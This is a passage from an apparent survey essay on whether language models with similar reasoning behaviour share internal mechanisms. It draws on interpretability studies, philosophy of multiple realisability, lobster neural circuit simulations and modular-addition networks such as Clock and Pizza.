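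1. Take two versions of each model that differ only in parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task. Both versions should still run the model's original algorithm.
2. Give all the versions the same inputs and record their hidden states.
3. Check whether a version of model A is closer to the other version of A than to a version of model B. "Closer" means that a linear function can more accurately predict one set of hidden states from the other, and vice versa. If so, add 1 to a running total $s$. Then do the same starting from model B.
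4. After $n$ rounds, calculate the score:

$$\text{congruity}=1-\left|\frac{s}{n}-1\right|$$

If the models share an algorithm, a version of A should be no closer to its sibling than to B, so the sibling wins about half of the $2n$ comparisons. Then $s$ is about $n$ and the score is close to 1. If the sibling always wins, $s$ is $2n$ and the score is 0. For example, 20 rounds give 40 comparisons, and if the sibling wins 30 of them, the score is 0.5.

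To test whether the score tracks real differences, Sun and Toneva needed networks whose algorithms they already knew. They used a programming language whose programs convert directly into transformers to write six solutions to permutation detection for lists of ten numbers. The table shows how the six solutions work on lists of three.

| Solution | Steps | On [3, 1, 2] | On [1, 2, 2] |
|---|---|---|---|
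| 1 | Sort, take the differences between neighbours, check that they are equal | 1, 1: yes | 1, 0: no |
| 2 | Sort downwards, add each number's position (from 0), check that the results are equal | 3, 3, 3: yes | 2, 3, 3: no |
| 3 | Sort, pair the list with its reverse, add each pair, check that the sums are equal | 4, 4, 4: yes | 3, 4, 3: no |
| 4 | Sort, check that odd and even numbers alternate | odd, even, odd: yes | odd, even, even: no |
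| 5 | Look for two equal numbers, then add neighbours and compare the sums | no equal pair: yes | two 2s: no |
| 6 | Replace each number with how many others are smaller, look for repeats | 2, 0, 1: yes | 0, 1, 1: no |

The first four solutions sort, and the last two look for duplicates. Solutions 1 and 3 would also accept [2, 2, 2], so strictly speaking the six do not all compute the same function, although such lists are rare when there are ten numbers.

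For each solution, researchers trained 100 variants meant to keep the same algorithm while changing almost everything else. The variants had between two and six layers, two to eight attention heads per layer, and hidden states of 32 to 2,048 numbers. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate.

Variants of the same solution scored high against one another. Sorting solutions averaged 0.43 among themselves, while sorting and counting solutions scored 0.01 against each other. A score of 0.43 means that the sibling was closer in about 79% of comparisons, and 0.01 means that it was closer in almost all of them. The 0.43 average covers the whole four-by-four block of sorting solutions, which seems to include each solution's high score against itself, so different sorting methods probably score lower than that against each other.

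The score therefore clearly separates the two families and also reflects differences within one of them. Solutions 1 to 4 count as one strategy if all that matters is whether a network sorts, but as four if it also matters how the network checks the sorted list.

Sun and Toneva then compared real language models on the name-completion task. Earlier circuit studies had found that the small and medium versions of GPT-2 use one circuit for this task, and that Pythia models of different sizes use another. The congruity scores were consistent with those findings, averaging 0.13 between the two families and 0.73 and 0.92 within them. Two of the Pythia models matched particular GPT-2 models better than expected, and the researchers don't know why.

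This comparison is less convincing than the one with hand-built networks. GPT-2 and Pythia were trained on different text and have different designs, and either difference could make their hidden states less alike even if they ran the same algorithm. A stronger test would compare two models from the same family that are known to solve a task differently, or two from different families that are known to solve it the same way.

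Their theory also shows why the level of description matters. For two algorithms $A_1$ and $A_2$, one of their results has the form

$$d_{\text{interp}}(A_1,A_2)\le\kappa(A_1)+\kappa(A_2)+d_{\text{repr}}+\text{error terms}$$

The left side is the distance between the set of networks that implement $A_1$ and the set that implement $A_2$. On the right, $d_{\text{repr}}$ is the distance between the two models' hidden states, and $\kappa(A)$ is the largest distance between any two implementations of $A$. Very different networks can fit a vague description such as "detects permutations somehow", so $\kappa$ is large and similar hidden states give almost no guarantee that the algorithms match. Step 1 of the procedure involves the same choice, because deciding which parts of a model "don't matter" determines what counts as the same algorithm.

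### The same features in different coordinates

Two networks could have the same features and still look unrelated when we compare their hidden states number by number, because training does little to favor one set of axes for those states over another. Similarly, two maps of the same city would give its buildings different coordinates if one had north at the top and the other had north-east.

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, argues that this accounts for most of the difference between separately trained networks of the same design. The main evidence comes from nine training runs of Pythia-70m, a language model with about 70 million parameters. McCann trained a *sparse autoencoder* on one run. This small extra network breaks hidden states down into a larger set of features, few of which are active at once, and then rebuilds the hidden states from them. The autoencoder failed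 badly on the other runs. In the later layers, its reconstructions were worse than always guessing the average hidden state.

McCann then fitted a single rotation for each pair of runs:

$$R=\arg\min_{O}\lVert A_N O-A_0\rVert$$

Here $A_0$ and $A_N$ are the two runs' hidden states on the same text, and $O$ ranges over the orthogonal matrices, which preserve all distances and angles. After rotation, the same autoencoder captured 85% to 99% of the variance in the other runs' hidden states. The rotations looked like random draws from all possible rotations, as expected if chance determined each run's axes.

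Good reconstruction is weaker evidence that the runs learned the same features than it may seem. In a smaller network that checks brackets, McCann's autoencoder captured 94% to 98% of the variance in random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real hidden states. A rotation could therefore score well by matching only the overall spread of two sets of hidden states.

A more direct check is whether a given feature is active on the same words in both runs. In the Pythia models, the average correlation between runs rose from almost zero before rotation to between 0.25 and 0.44 after it. That is a real improvement, but the runs may still have learned partly different features.

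The bracket networks also differed in ways that rotation did not remove. McCann used one network to predict how much damage removing each component of another would cause. Even after alignment, the predictions correlated with the measured damage at only 0.52 to 0.69. The networks gave nearly identical answers but relied on their components to different degrees. All these results come from small models with the same architecture, and a simple rotation is not defined between models whose hidden states have different lengths.

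### Where, when and how mechanisms can match

Since networks can match in some ways and not in others, Trott lists five respects in which a mechanism in one model can correspond to a mechanism in another:

- *Functional*: components do the same job, wherever they are.
- *Positional*: they are at a similar depth in the network.
- *Developmental*: they appear at a similar point in training.
- *Relational*: they connect to other components in the same way.
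- *Configurational*: they have a similar geometry, for instance by occupying the same region of the space of possible weights.

He tested this on attention heads that look at the previous token, using nine training runs for each of four Pythia model sizes. In nearly all the runs, these heads emerged after about a thousand training steps, or roughly two billion tokens, but their position in the network varied much more than their timing.

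Larger models show a similar split. In *What, Where, and How*, Wilam (2026) compared two code-writing models, Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder, on 58 Python concepts and 57 Rust concepts. For each concept, such as a loop, he looked for neurons that respond to the concept itself and not just to its keyword. Concepts with more neurons of their own in one model tended to have more in the other, with correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. But this concept-specific processing was clearest around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and layers 6 to 7 in DeepSeek. The correlations measure similarity in what the models represent, so they don't establish whether the models use those representations in the same steps.

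Comparisons of circuits also depend on the threshold researchers choose. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 small recurrent networks to track whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. All were 100% accurate. The researchers then looked for the smallest set of neurons that carries the answer, counting a set only if replacing it changed the output as expected more than 90% of the time. Ten networks needed two neurons, nineteen needed three and one needed four.

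They did the same for the name-completion task with five language models that differed only in their random starting point. At a lower threshold, every model needed two attention heads, but at 95% some needed two and others three. One model's count went from two to three and back during the second half of its training. It would be odd to say this model changed its strategy twice, so a difference in circuit size is weak evidence of a difference in strategy.

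### A working standard

From here on, two models count as using the same strategy for a task if one algorithm, described in enough detail to exclude a specific rival, meets three conditions in both of them:

- Both models compute the algorithm's intermediate results, and each result depends on the earlier ones in the way the algorithm requires.
- Changing an intermediate result changes each model's answer as the algorithm predicts, including on kinds of input that the researchers did not use to find it.
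- The map from hidden states to intermediate results is simple, and the researchers fix its form in advance. The same kind of map fits much less well when they try it on an untrained network or with the rival algorithm.

Two models can share a strategy even if they implement it in different layers, with different numbers of heads or along different axes. Whether they share one depends on which algorithms are being compared. Suppose two networks detect permutations by sorting, one in ascending order and the other in descending order. They share a strategy if the comparison is between sorting and counting, but not if it is between ascending and descending sorting.

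If a model writes a reasoning trace, we also have to specify whether a description of its strategy covers the written steps or the computation inside each forward pass, because two models can match in one and differ in the other.

Few studies of large models test all three conditions. Most collect weaker evidence by measuring how similar the models' hidden states are, for instance with a score called CKA, or how much their circuits overlap.

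## Does the same output leave the mechanism open?

A short argument supports the many-mechanisms hypothesis:

1. Whether a trace is legible depends only on its text and on who reads it.
2. Different mechanisms can produce the same text.
3. So two models can both write legible traces without sharing a mechanism.

Step 1 follows from how researchers measure legibility. Their human raters, AI judges and small reader models all worked only from text. Requiring a legible trace to reflect the computation behind it would merge legibility with faithfulness, and reading a trace would no longer be enough to tell whether it was legible.

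Step 2 is easy to establish in principle. One program could store a worked solution to 17 × 24 and print it on request, while another could work out the same lines one at a time. Trained models also give some reason to think that written steps can differ from the computation behind an answer. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), researchers trained models the size of GPT-2 on school-level maths problems whose solutions a program can check. Even when models were trained only on valid traces, 31.6% of their correct answers to the hardest problems came with an invalid trace. Other models, trained on traces swapped between unrelated problems, never wrote a valid trace but still correctly answered 82% of problems like those in training.

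A model can therefore reach many of these answers without writing valid steps, so a model that does write valid steps may not be relying on them. The experiments did not examine the models' internal computation, and a model may reason soundly internally even when its written trace is invalid. Pan and colleagues describe studies of internal computation that found several pathways running in parallel, along with shortcuts, while a model wrote its steps one by one.

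Step 3 concludes only that many mechanisms are *possible*. That is too weak to establish the many-mechanisms hypothesis, which holds that trained language models *actually* use many.

### The same argument about minds

Philosophers have argued about a similar inference since the 1960s. The identity theory holds that each kind of mental state is a kind of brain state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, Hilary Putnam objected in 1967 that mammals, birds, reptiles and octopuses all seem able to feel pain, although their nervous systems are very different. If many physical states can realise pain, then pain can't be identical to any one of them. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science says that memory is probably multiply realisable, while water is not.

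Jerry Fodor extended the argument to whole sciences in 1974. Reducing psychology to physics would require matching each psychological kind with a physical kind. But a psychological kind might match only a long list of unrelated physical states, and no law of physics would be about that list. By analogy, "writes legible reasoning" might correspond to a list of mechanisms with nothing in common except the text they produce.

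The weak and strong conclusions correspond here to multiple *realisability* and multiple *realisation*. Putnam could use imaginary cases, such as robots and Martians, because he took identity theorists to be claiming a law of nature, which would have to cover any creature that could exist. The single-strategy hypothesis covers only the capable models that people have trained or are likely to train, so an imaginary model with a different mechanism does not refute it.

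### When are two mechanisms really different?

Putnam's critics have mostly questioned whether the supposed examples are as varied as they look. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that philosophers were describing mental states and brains at different levels of detail. Philosophers described pain so broadly that humans and octopuses share it, but described brains so finely that any two species differ. Bechtel and Mundale expected mental states and brain states to correspond if both were described at the same level of detail. They pointed out that neuroscientists learn a lot about human vision from other species, which would be surprising if each species saw by a different mechanism.

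Researchers can easily make the same mistake when comparing language models, by setting a very coarse description of behavior ("both models write clear steps") against a very fine description of mechanism ("their weights differ"). A fair comparison would describe both at a similar level of detail, for instance by testing whether models that make the same kinds of mistake in the same places also compute the same intermediate results.

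There may be no single correct level of description, though. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) argues that mechanisms sit inside other mechanisms and that no one level is the real one. The choice of level can have large effects. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely it is that current language models are conscious. Their illustrative figures ranged from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending as much on which level they treated as critical as on how they read the evidence.

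Lawrence Shapiro objected in 2000 that only some differences make for different realisations. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one are not two realisations of a corkscrew in any interesting sense, because the metal makes no difference to how they pull corks. If two devices do work in importantly different ways, Shapiro thinks they will have little in common beyond dull truths such as "all mousetraps can catch mice". So either the realisations are not really different, or the category they share is not very useful.

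Jaegwon Kim described a similar dilemma in 1992. He accepted that pain might have one physical basis in humans and another in octopuses, and thought science could study each separately. But he argued that if the two bases have different causal powers, human pain and octopus pain are different scientific kinds that share a name. Colin Klein later made the point with brittleness, since few discoveries about brittle steel apply to brittle glass.

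Kim's and Klein's arguments do not support the single-strategy hypothesis. If they apply to language models, "legible reasoning" is a label for several different things, and a finding about one model's reasoning may not hold for another.

Thomas Polger and Shapiro turned these worries into a test. Two systems must be "differently the same", meaning that they perform the same function in different ways and that the differences contribute to what they have in common. The test is demanding, and they think real cases are fairly rare. It is also hard to apply. In 2012 they denied that camera eyes and the compound eyes of insects pass, but in their 2016 book they decided that they do.

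Under this test, two networks that store the same sorted list in different layers would be like the two corkscrews. There is a much stronger case that a network that sorts and one that counts duplicates do the same thing in relevantly different ways.

Ken Aizawa's reply to the critics describes another kind of case, *compensatory differences*. When several properties jointly produce a result, one can change a great deal without affecting the result if another changes to make up for it. The result is then exactly the same, partly because of these differences.

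### Twenty million model circuits

The best-known biological example of compensation comes from lobsters. A small cluster of neurons produces the pyloric rhythm, a repeating pattern that helps move the stomach. In outline, a pacemaker silences two kinds of follower neuron, which then fire one after the other.

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated this circuit with three model neurons and seven connections, or synapses. They gave each synapse five or six possible strengths, from absent to strong enough to override the receiving neuron, and used five or six versions of each neuron. They tried every combination, for a total of 20,250,000 circuits.

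They then compared the output with recordings from 99 lobsters, using 15 measurements such as the lengths of bursts and gaps. In 452,516 circuits, or 2.2%, all 15 were within the normal range. These circuits included all 150 combinations of model neurons, and six of the seven synapses varied over the whole range of strengths. Two of the circuits had almost the same rhythm even though every conductance compared differed at least threefold.

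A stricter match did not narrow the range of circuits much. The researchers picked a fast, a medium and a slow rhythm and kept only circuits within 10% of one of them on all 15 measurements. Hundreds remained in each group, and the strengths of most synapses still covered their full range. A more recent study, *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, found similar variation in another set of model circuits. All of these circuits fired in the same order, but seven of their 15 parameters spanned more than 94% of the allowed range.

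The exception was the synapse from the first follower to the second, which was almost always weak in Prinz and colleagues' working circuits, as it is in the real animal. So we can infer something about the mechanism from the rhythm, but most of it remains open. A critic following Shapiro could also say that these circuits are many settings of a single strategy, because they all have the same basic arrangement of pacemaker and followers.

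The simulations also can't show that real lobsters vary this much. Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether a database of models is the right tool for learning how animals build their circuits. Moving from the weak conclusion to the strong one requires experiments on real animals.

Some of the best evidence of this kind comes from *Tritonia*, a sea slug. The animals normally swim alike, but cutting one bundle of nerve fibres stops about half of them from swimming, according to *The Consistency of Gastropod Identified Neurons Distinguishes Intra-Individual Plasticity From Inter-Individual Variability*. Sakurai, Tamvacakis and Katz (2014), in *Hidden synaptic differences in a neural circuit underlie differential behavioral susceptibility*, traced the difference to the strength of one inhibitory synapse. Artificially strengthening or weakening this synapse changed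 how badly the cut impaired the swimming pattern, but didn't affect the circuit's normal operation. *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability* describes a similar effect in crustaceans, whose pyloric circuits produce similar rhythms under normal conditions but break down in different ways at extreme temperatures.

These animals behave alike but differ internally, and only an intervention revealed this. However, they differ in the strength of their connections, so these are variations in implementation rather than a new way of swimming.

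### Changing the hidden states without changing the output

Compensation has an exact form in artificial networks. The simplest case is a network with two layers of weights and no other operations. The first layer turns the input $x$ into a hidden state $h=W_1x$, and the second turns that into the output $y=W_2h$. Now take any invertible matrix $G$ and replace $W_1$ with $GW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2G^{-1}$. The output becomes

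$$y'=(W_2G^{-1})(GW_1)x=W_2W_1x=y$$

The function is unchanged because the second layer undoes what $G$ did to the first, but the hidden states change from $h$ to $Gh$. If the columns of $H$ are the hidden states for a set of inputs, their pairwise similarities are $H^{\top}H$ before the change and $H^{\top}G^{\top}GH$ after it. If $G$ is a rotation or reflection, $G^{\top}G$ is the identity matrix and the similarities stay the same. Other choices of $G$ generally alter them.

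Suppose a network has to add two numbers. Network A passes both numbers to its hidden layer and adds them in the second layer. Network B is A with its hidden layer transformed by $G=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$, which multiplies the first hidden number by four. Network C adds the numbers in its first layer and stores half the sum.

| Network | Hidden state for (1, 1) | Hidden state for (2, 1) | Hidden state for (1, 3) | Output weights | Outputs |
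|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (1, 3) | 1, 1 | 2, 3, 4 |
| B | (4, 1) | (8, 1) | (4, 3) | ¼, 1 | 2, 3, 4 |
| C | (1, 0) | (1.5, 0) | (2, 0) | 2, 0 | 2, 3, 4 |

In network A, the hidden state for (1, 1) is at a distance of 1 from the state for (2, 1) and 2 from the state for (1, 3). In network B, those distances are 4 and 2, so the state for (1, 3) is the closer one. Anyone who judged the networks by which inputs they represent as similar would conclude that they work differently.

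A linear probe may miss this change. In A, a probe can read the first input number directly from the first hidden number. The same probe gives 4 instead of 1 if it is used on B without retraining. But researchers usually train a new probe for each network, and the new one would learn to divide by four. In general, a probe with weights $p$ on the old hidden states becomes $pG^{-1}$ on the new ones and gives identical results.

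Network C, by contrast, has the same hidden state for (1, 3) and (2, 2), so no probe can recover the first number from it. By a reasonable standard, A and B use the same strategy in different coordinates, while C does the addition in a different place and keeps different information.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out the full set of weights that solve any given task in such a network. Some solutions allow almost any arrangement of hidden states. They showed this by arranging a network's hidden states in the shape of an elephant without changing its answers. They also took a non-linear network that classifies handwritten digits and rearranged its hidden states for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants. Its predicted label for every training image stayed the same.

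Braun and colleagues also tested a common method of comparing networks, in which a linear function predicts one network's hidden states from another's. The accuracy of the prediction depended mainly on which type of solution each network had, and much less on whether the two computed the same function. An accurate prediction can therefore be misleading about whether two networks compute the same function.

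The elephants were the researchers' choice, of course, and ordinary training would hardly produce them. This is a proof of the weak conclusion.

### What an experiment can establish

He and colleagues ask when an experiment of any length could show which mechanism a system has. They begin with two small systems that behave identically. The first is a *recurrent* network, whose units feed back into one another. Each of its four units computes whether an odd number of the other three are on, with some random errors. The second is a *feed-forward* chain, in which each unit copies the one before it, also with errors.

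The input is the starting state of one unit, and the output is the state of a chosen unit two updates later. In the recurrent network the signal travels through all the other units, and in the chain it travels along a single path. To compare them, define a unit's *fidelity* as $2p-1$, where $p$ is the probability that it gets its result right. Fidelities multiply along the way:

- Recurrent network: 0.56 × 0.60 × 0.66 × 0.70 ≈ 0.155
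- Chain: 0.394 × 0.394 ≈ 0.155

Both outputs therefore match the input about 58% of the time, whatever the starting states of the other units. He and colleagues prove that every recurrent network of this general type has a feed-forward counterpart for any chosen number of updates.

To measure what an experiment can show, they define an *information distance*. Let $\theta$ be the system's true mechanism and $\mathcal{H}$ the set of rival mechanisms for which some claim about the system is false. An action $a$ is one kind of trial, such as giving an input or changing an internal unit and recording what follows. With $P^a_\theta$ as the probabilities of the outcomes and $w_a$ as the share of trials spent on each action,

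$$D^*(\theta)=\max_{w}\,\inf_{\theta'\in\overline{\mathcal{H}}}\,\sum_a w_a\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(P^a_\theta\,\|\,P^a_{\theta'}\right)$$

Here $\overline{\mathcal{H}}$ also includes mechanisms at the edge of the rival set. $D^*$ measures how much an average trial helps to distinguish the true mechanism from the rival that is hardest to tell apart from it, given the best mix of trials. If a researcher accepts a probability $\alpha$ of wrongly asserting the claim, the experiment needs at least $\log(1/\alpha)/D^*$ trials on average. With $\alpha$ at 0.05 and $D^*$ at 0.1, that is about 30 trials. If $D^*$ is zero, no number of trials is enough.

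For the recurrent network and its twin, $D^*$ is zero if the researcher only sets the input and reads the output after two updates. It would also be zero for traces if a rival mechanism gave every possible text the same probability as the original mechanism does, so a researcher who only collects traces could never rule out the rival.

But a slightly different behavioural test would separate the twins, because their outputs differ after one update or three. Recordings from inside the systems also separate them. Recording one interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right system after about 17 trials, and recording all four gives the same odds after about four. Two language models' text would be completely uninformative about their mechanisms only if the models agreed on every prompt anyone might try, and real models never match that closely. Identifying the mechanism is still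 difficult in practice because many different mechanisms fit the text about equally well.

He and colleagues also studied networks whose mechanisms came from training, including the 30 equally accurate recurrent networks whose circuits had two, three or four units. In the name-completion task, OpenAI's original GPT-2 small needed three attention heads to carry the answer more than 90% of the time. The five models that have the same architecture and differed from each other only in their random starting point needed two heads each. In each of the five, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads was enough, and no two models had the same pair.

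In all five pairs that He and colleagues list, one head is in layer 8 and the other is in layer 9 or 10. That looks more like one general arrangement with different details than five different strategies. The original GPT-2 used heads in layers 7 and 8, but it was also trained with a different recipe, so that difference is harder to interpret.

Larger models vary too. Three Qwen2.5 models all named countries' capitals with at least 99.9% accuracy. The smallest set of attention heads sufficient for the task contained two heads in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and three in both a smaller and a larger model. These counts are again weak evidence that the models use different strategies, and they are no evidence about how models produce long written solutions.

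### Do size, data and training narrow the options?

A defender of the single-strategy hypothesis can accept the mathematics and reply that real models can't use just any mechanism that works. A table of all products of two four-digit numbers would have 81 million entries, so a model of limited size has to find a more compact method. Models also learn from much the same text with much the same objective. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes a version of universality that applies only to large enough networks, and perhaps only if they share training data or a task.

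Braun and colleagues' results give this reply some mathematical support. They asked which solutions suffer least when small random errors affect the weights. With the errors suitably scaled, the expected damage grows with

$$\lVert W_1X\rVert^2+\lVert W_2\rVert^2$$

where $X$ contains the inputs. For the three adding networks, this comes to 19 for A, about 108 for B and 11.25 for C, and the lowest possible value is about 10.8. Pressure to withstand such errors would thus favour C, which keeps only the sum. Among the best solutions, the hidden states are the same apart from a rotation or reflection. This fits McCann's finding that rotation removed much of the difference between separately trained language models, although those models are far more complicated.

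Requiring networks to withstand noise in their inputs, or to do well on new examples, still left the arrangement of their hidden states largely free. Training methods often favor small weights, which may push networks in the same direction as errors in the weights do, but nobody has shown that this is enough to determine the mechanism of a large language model.

Requiring the same parts to do many things may also reduce the number of possible mechanisms. Prinz and colleagues suggest that fewer of their circuits would qualify if each had to work under the various chemical signals that alter the real rhythm. A language model faces a much stricter requirement because it has to handle arithmetic, law and cooking with one set of weights.

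The reply is therefore plausible, but narrowing the options can still leave many. Prinz and colleagues' criteria eliminated almost 98% of the circuits and left more than 450,000. The recurrent networks in He and colleagues' study shared a design, a task and a training method, but still ended up with circuits of different sizes. In both cases, implementations varied more than strategies, so someone could reasonably expect language models to share strategies but differ in almost every detail of implementation.

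Nobody can work out from first principles how strong these pressures are in a language model, so only evidence from trained models can settle the strong conclusion. That evidence would have to include models that write equally legible steps but compute different intermediate results, or that respond differently when researchers change the same result. The clearest place to look for different algorithms is networks trained on one small task, such as modular addition, where researchers can work out the whole computation.

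## What do tasks small enough to analyse fully show?

Modular addition is addition that wraps round like the hours on a clock, so that 9 + 5 is 2 modulo 12. It is a popular test case because small networks can learn it perfectly and researchers can check every possible input. In 2023 it seemed to be a clear example of similar networks learning different algorithms for the same task. By the end of 2025, closer measurement had shown that the algorithms differed much less than they had seemed to.

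### Addition as rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the possible pairs of numbers. The network soon memorised those pairs, but it took about 10,000 passes through them before it could add pairs it had never seen, a delay researchers call *grokking*.

By then the network was placing numbers on circles. For a modulus $p$, a circle of frequency $k$ puts the number $a$ at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k=2\pi k/p$. The network combined the sines and cosines of the two input angles to get those of their sum, as in the identity

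$$\cos(w_k(a+b))=\cos(w_ka)\cos(w_kb)-\sin(w_ka)\sin(w_kb)$$

It then gave each possible answer $c$ a score, or *logit*, based on $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which is largest when $c$ is correct. The network added the scores from five circles with different frequencies because some wrong answers score nearly as well on any one circle, but only the correct answer scores well on all five.

A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

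### Clock and Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this algorithm *Clock* and described an apparent alternative, *Pizza*. They trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. Networks with ordinary attention seemed to use Clock. Others had constant attention, which gives every token the same weight, so they had no easy way to multiply the two inputs' values together as the identity requires. These networks seemed to use Pizza, which averages the two points on the circle and finds the answer from the direction of the average.

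The table shows both algorithms computing 9 + 5 modulo 12 on a circle of frequency 1, where each number is 30° past the previous one.

| Step | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| Place the inputs | 9 at 270°, 5 at 150° | 9 at (0, −1), 5 at (−0.87, 0.5) |
| Combine them | 270° + 150° = 420° | The average is (−0.43, −0.25), which lies at 210° |
| Find the answer | 420° is the same as 60°, the position of 2 | Twice 210° is 420°, the same as 60°, the position of 2 |

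A network can double an angle without multiplying, because $|\cos t|-|\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. Absolute values are easy to build from ReLU neurons, which leave positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. For an average point $(x,y)$, the network can calculate $|x|-|y|$ and $(|x+y|-|x-y|)/\sqrt{2}$. In the example these come to 0.18 and 0.35, the coordinates of a point at about 63°, and the closest number is still 2.

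The two algorithms score a possible answer $c$ as follows:

$$Q_{\text{Clock}}=\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

$$Q_{\text{Pizza}}=\left|\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor in Pizza is the average point's distance from the centre, which is 0.5 for 9 and 5. It is zero for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, such as 9 and 3, because their average is the centre, which has no direction. Using several circles avoids this problem because numbers that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a constant-attention network to one of its circles, it got 32.8% of sums right, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

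"The Clock and the Pizza" used the formulas to tell the algorithms apart. In the constant-attention network, the score for the correct answer depended strongly on the distance between the inputs, as expected for the Pizza algorithm. The dependence was much weaker in the ordinary network. Pizza also treats its two inputs symmetrically, so a small change to the vector for either one should affect the score in the same way. The similarity between the two effects was 99% in the constant-attention network and 33% in the ordinary one.

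As the researchers gradually changed the networks' attention from constant to ordinary, the networks switched from Pizza to Clock at a fairly sharp boundary, though some appeared to mix the two. All the networks they compared were perfectly accurate, so nobody could have detected the switch from the answers alone. This looked like strong evidence for the many-mechanisms hypothesis.

### From two algorithms back to nearly one

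In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues examined the point in the network where Clock and Pizza should differ. They grouped neurons by frequency and recorded each group's input just after attention. In a network that uses Clock, all pairs with the same sum should land on the same point of a circle, while in one that uses Pizza, the pairs should fill a disc.

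They found a disc in both kinds of network, including a "Clock" network that Zhong and colleagues published. Two principal components, the directions in which activity varies most, accounted for more than 99% of the variance.

The reason lies in the form of the neurons. The input to a first-layer neuron is close to

$$N(a,b)=\cos(w_ka+\phi_L)+\cos(w_kb+\phi_R)$$

where the phases $\phi_L$ and $\phi_R$ shift the two waves. If the two phases are equal in every neuron, the whole group depends on only two quantities, $\cos w_ka+\cos w_kb$ and $\sin w_ka+\sin w_kb$. These are the coordinates of Pizza's average point, doubled, and they trace out a disc. If the phases are independent, the group needs all four sines and cosines, and the points form a *torus*, the surface of a ring doughnut.

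Only one of the four designs in the study formed a torus. It had no attention and received its two inputs side by side instead of added together. Four principal components each accounted for about a quarter of its variance.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally, and that all four designs carry out the same map from a torus to a circle. These two conclusions rest on different kinds of argument. They group Clock with Pizza because of a finer measurement. Zhong and colleagues had inferred the hidden computation mainly from scores and gradients, but the hidden activity did not match what they had inferred for Clock.

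A coarser description puts the disc and the torus in one family, because adding the torus's coordinates in pairs flattens it into a disc. But for addition on a clock face, the torus places 9 + 3 and 8 + 2 at different points, while the disc places both at its centre. The networks therefore hold different information at that stage, much like the two adding networks, one of which stored both numbers and the other only their sum.

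The constant-attention and ordinary networks also differ slightly. A few neurons in the ordinary networks respond directly to the sum of the inputs, as Clock would predict, because attention does a little multiplying. The gradient test still separates the two designs fairly well. The distance between their sets of results was 0.78, compared with 1.35 for the most different pair of designs. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues call the distance small, which better describes the 0.21 from the test based on the distance between inputs.

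An earlier paper by members of the same group, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), describes these networks even more coarsely. It treats all of them as approximating the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets someone identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13.

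Each neuron in the networks is active for a set of answers that are close together on its circle, and the overlap between several such sets picks out one answer. The number of circles a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. McCracken and colleagues tested networks with one to four layers, and in most settings they could replace the first-layer neurons with ideal waves without losing accuracy. They compare Clock and Pizza to two programs that run the same search with different data structures.

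This description rules out a memorised table of sums, but it doesn't specify how a network combines its inputs, which is what Zhong and colleagues were asking. Comparing models at that level would still require the finer measurements.

Clock and Pizza were never a complete list of strategies, either. Only 34% of Zhong and colleagues' one-layer networks arranged their numbers in clean circles, and only 6% to 12% of the deeper ones did. The rest arranged them in lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later study. McCracken and colleagues found wave-like neurons across a wide range of training settings, which suggests that many of these networks may contain them too. Even so, the very small model in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) had periodic outputs without arranging its inputs in a clean circle.

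### What chance and training decide

Networks that share the periodic algorithm still use different circles. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains this by a competition between frequencies inside each neuron. A neuron starts with a random mixture of frequencies, and training strengthens the one with the best combination of initial size and phase alignment until it dominates the rest. The frequency a neuron ends up with therefore depends on its random start.

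The training method can also change how many neurons carry out the same computation, so circuit size is again a poor guide to the algorithm. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), networks with the same data and starting weights learned the same periodic computation, but the learning rule determined whether it was concentrated in a small group of neurons or spread over nearly all of them.

The algorithm can persist even in networks that get almost every answer wrong. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) describes networks trained on so many wrong labels that their accuracy was only 0.40%. Their neurons still mostly had the right phase relation, in which the output phase equals the sum of the two input phases. Idealised networks built from those phases reached 95.8% accuracy.

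### Two explanations of the same networks

Modular addition is one example of a *group*, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them and a way to undo each one. Another group contains the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. *A Toy Model of Universality* proposed that networks trained on such groups turn each element into a matrix $\rho$, multiply the two input matrices, and score each possible answer $c$ by

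$$\operatorname{tr}\left(\rho(a)\rho(b)\rho(c^{-1})\right)$$

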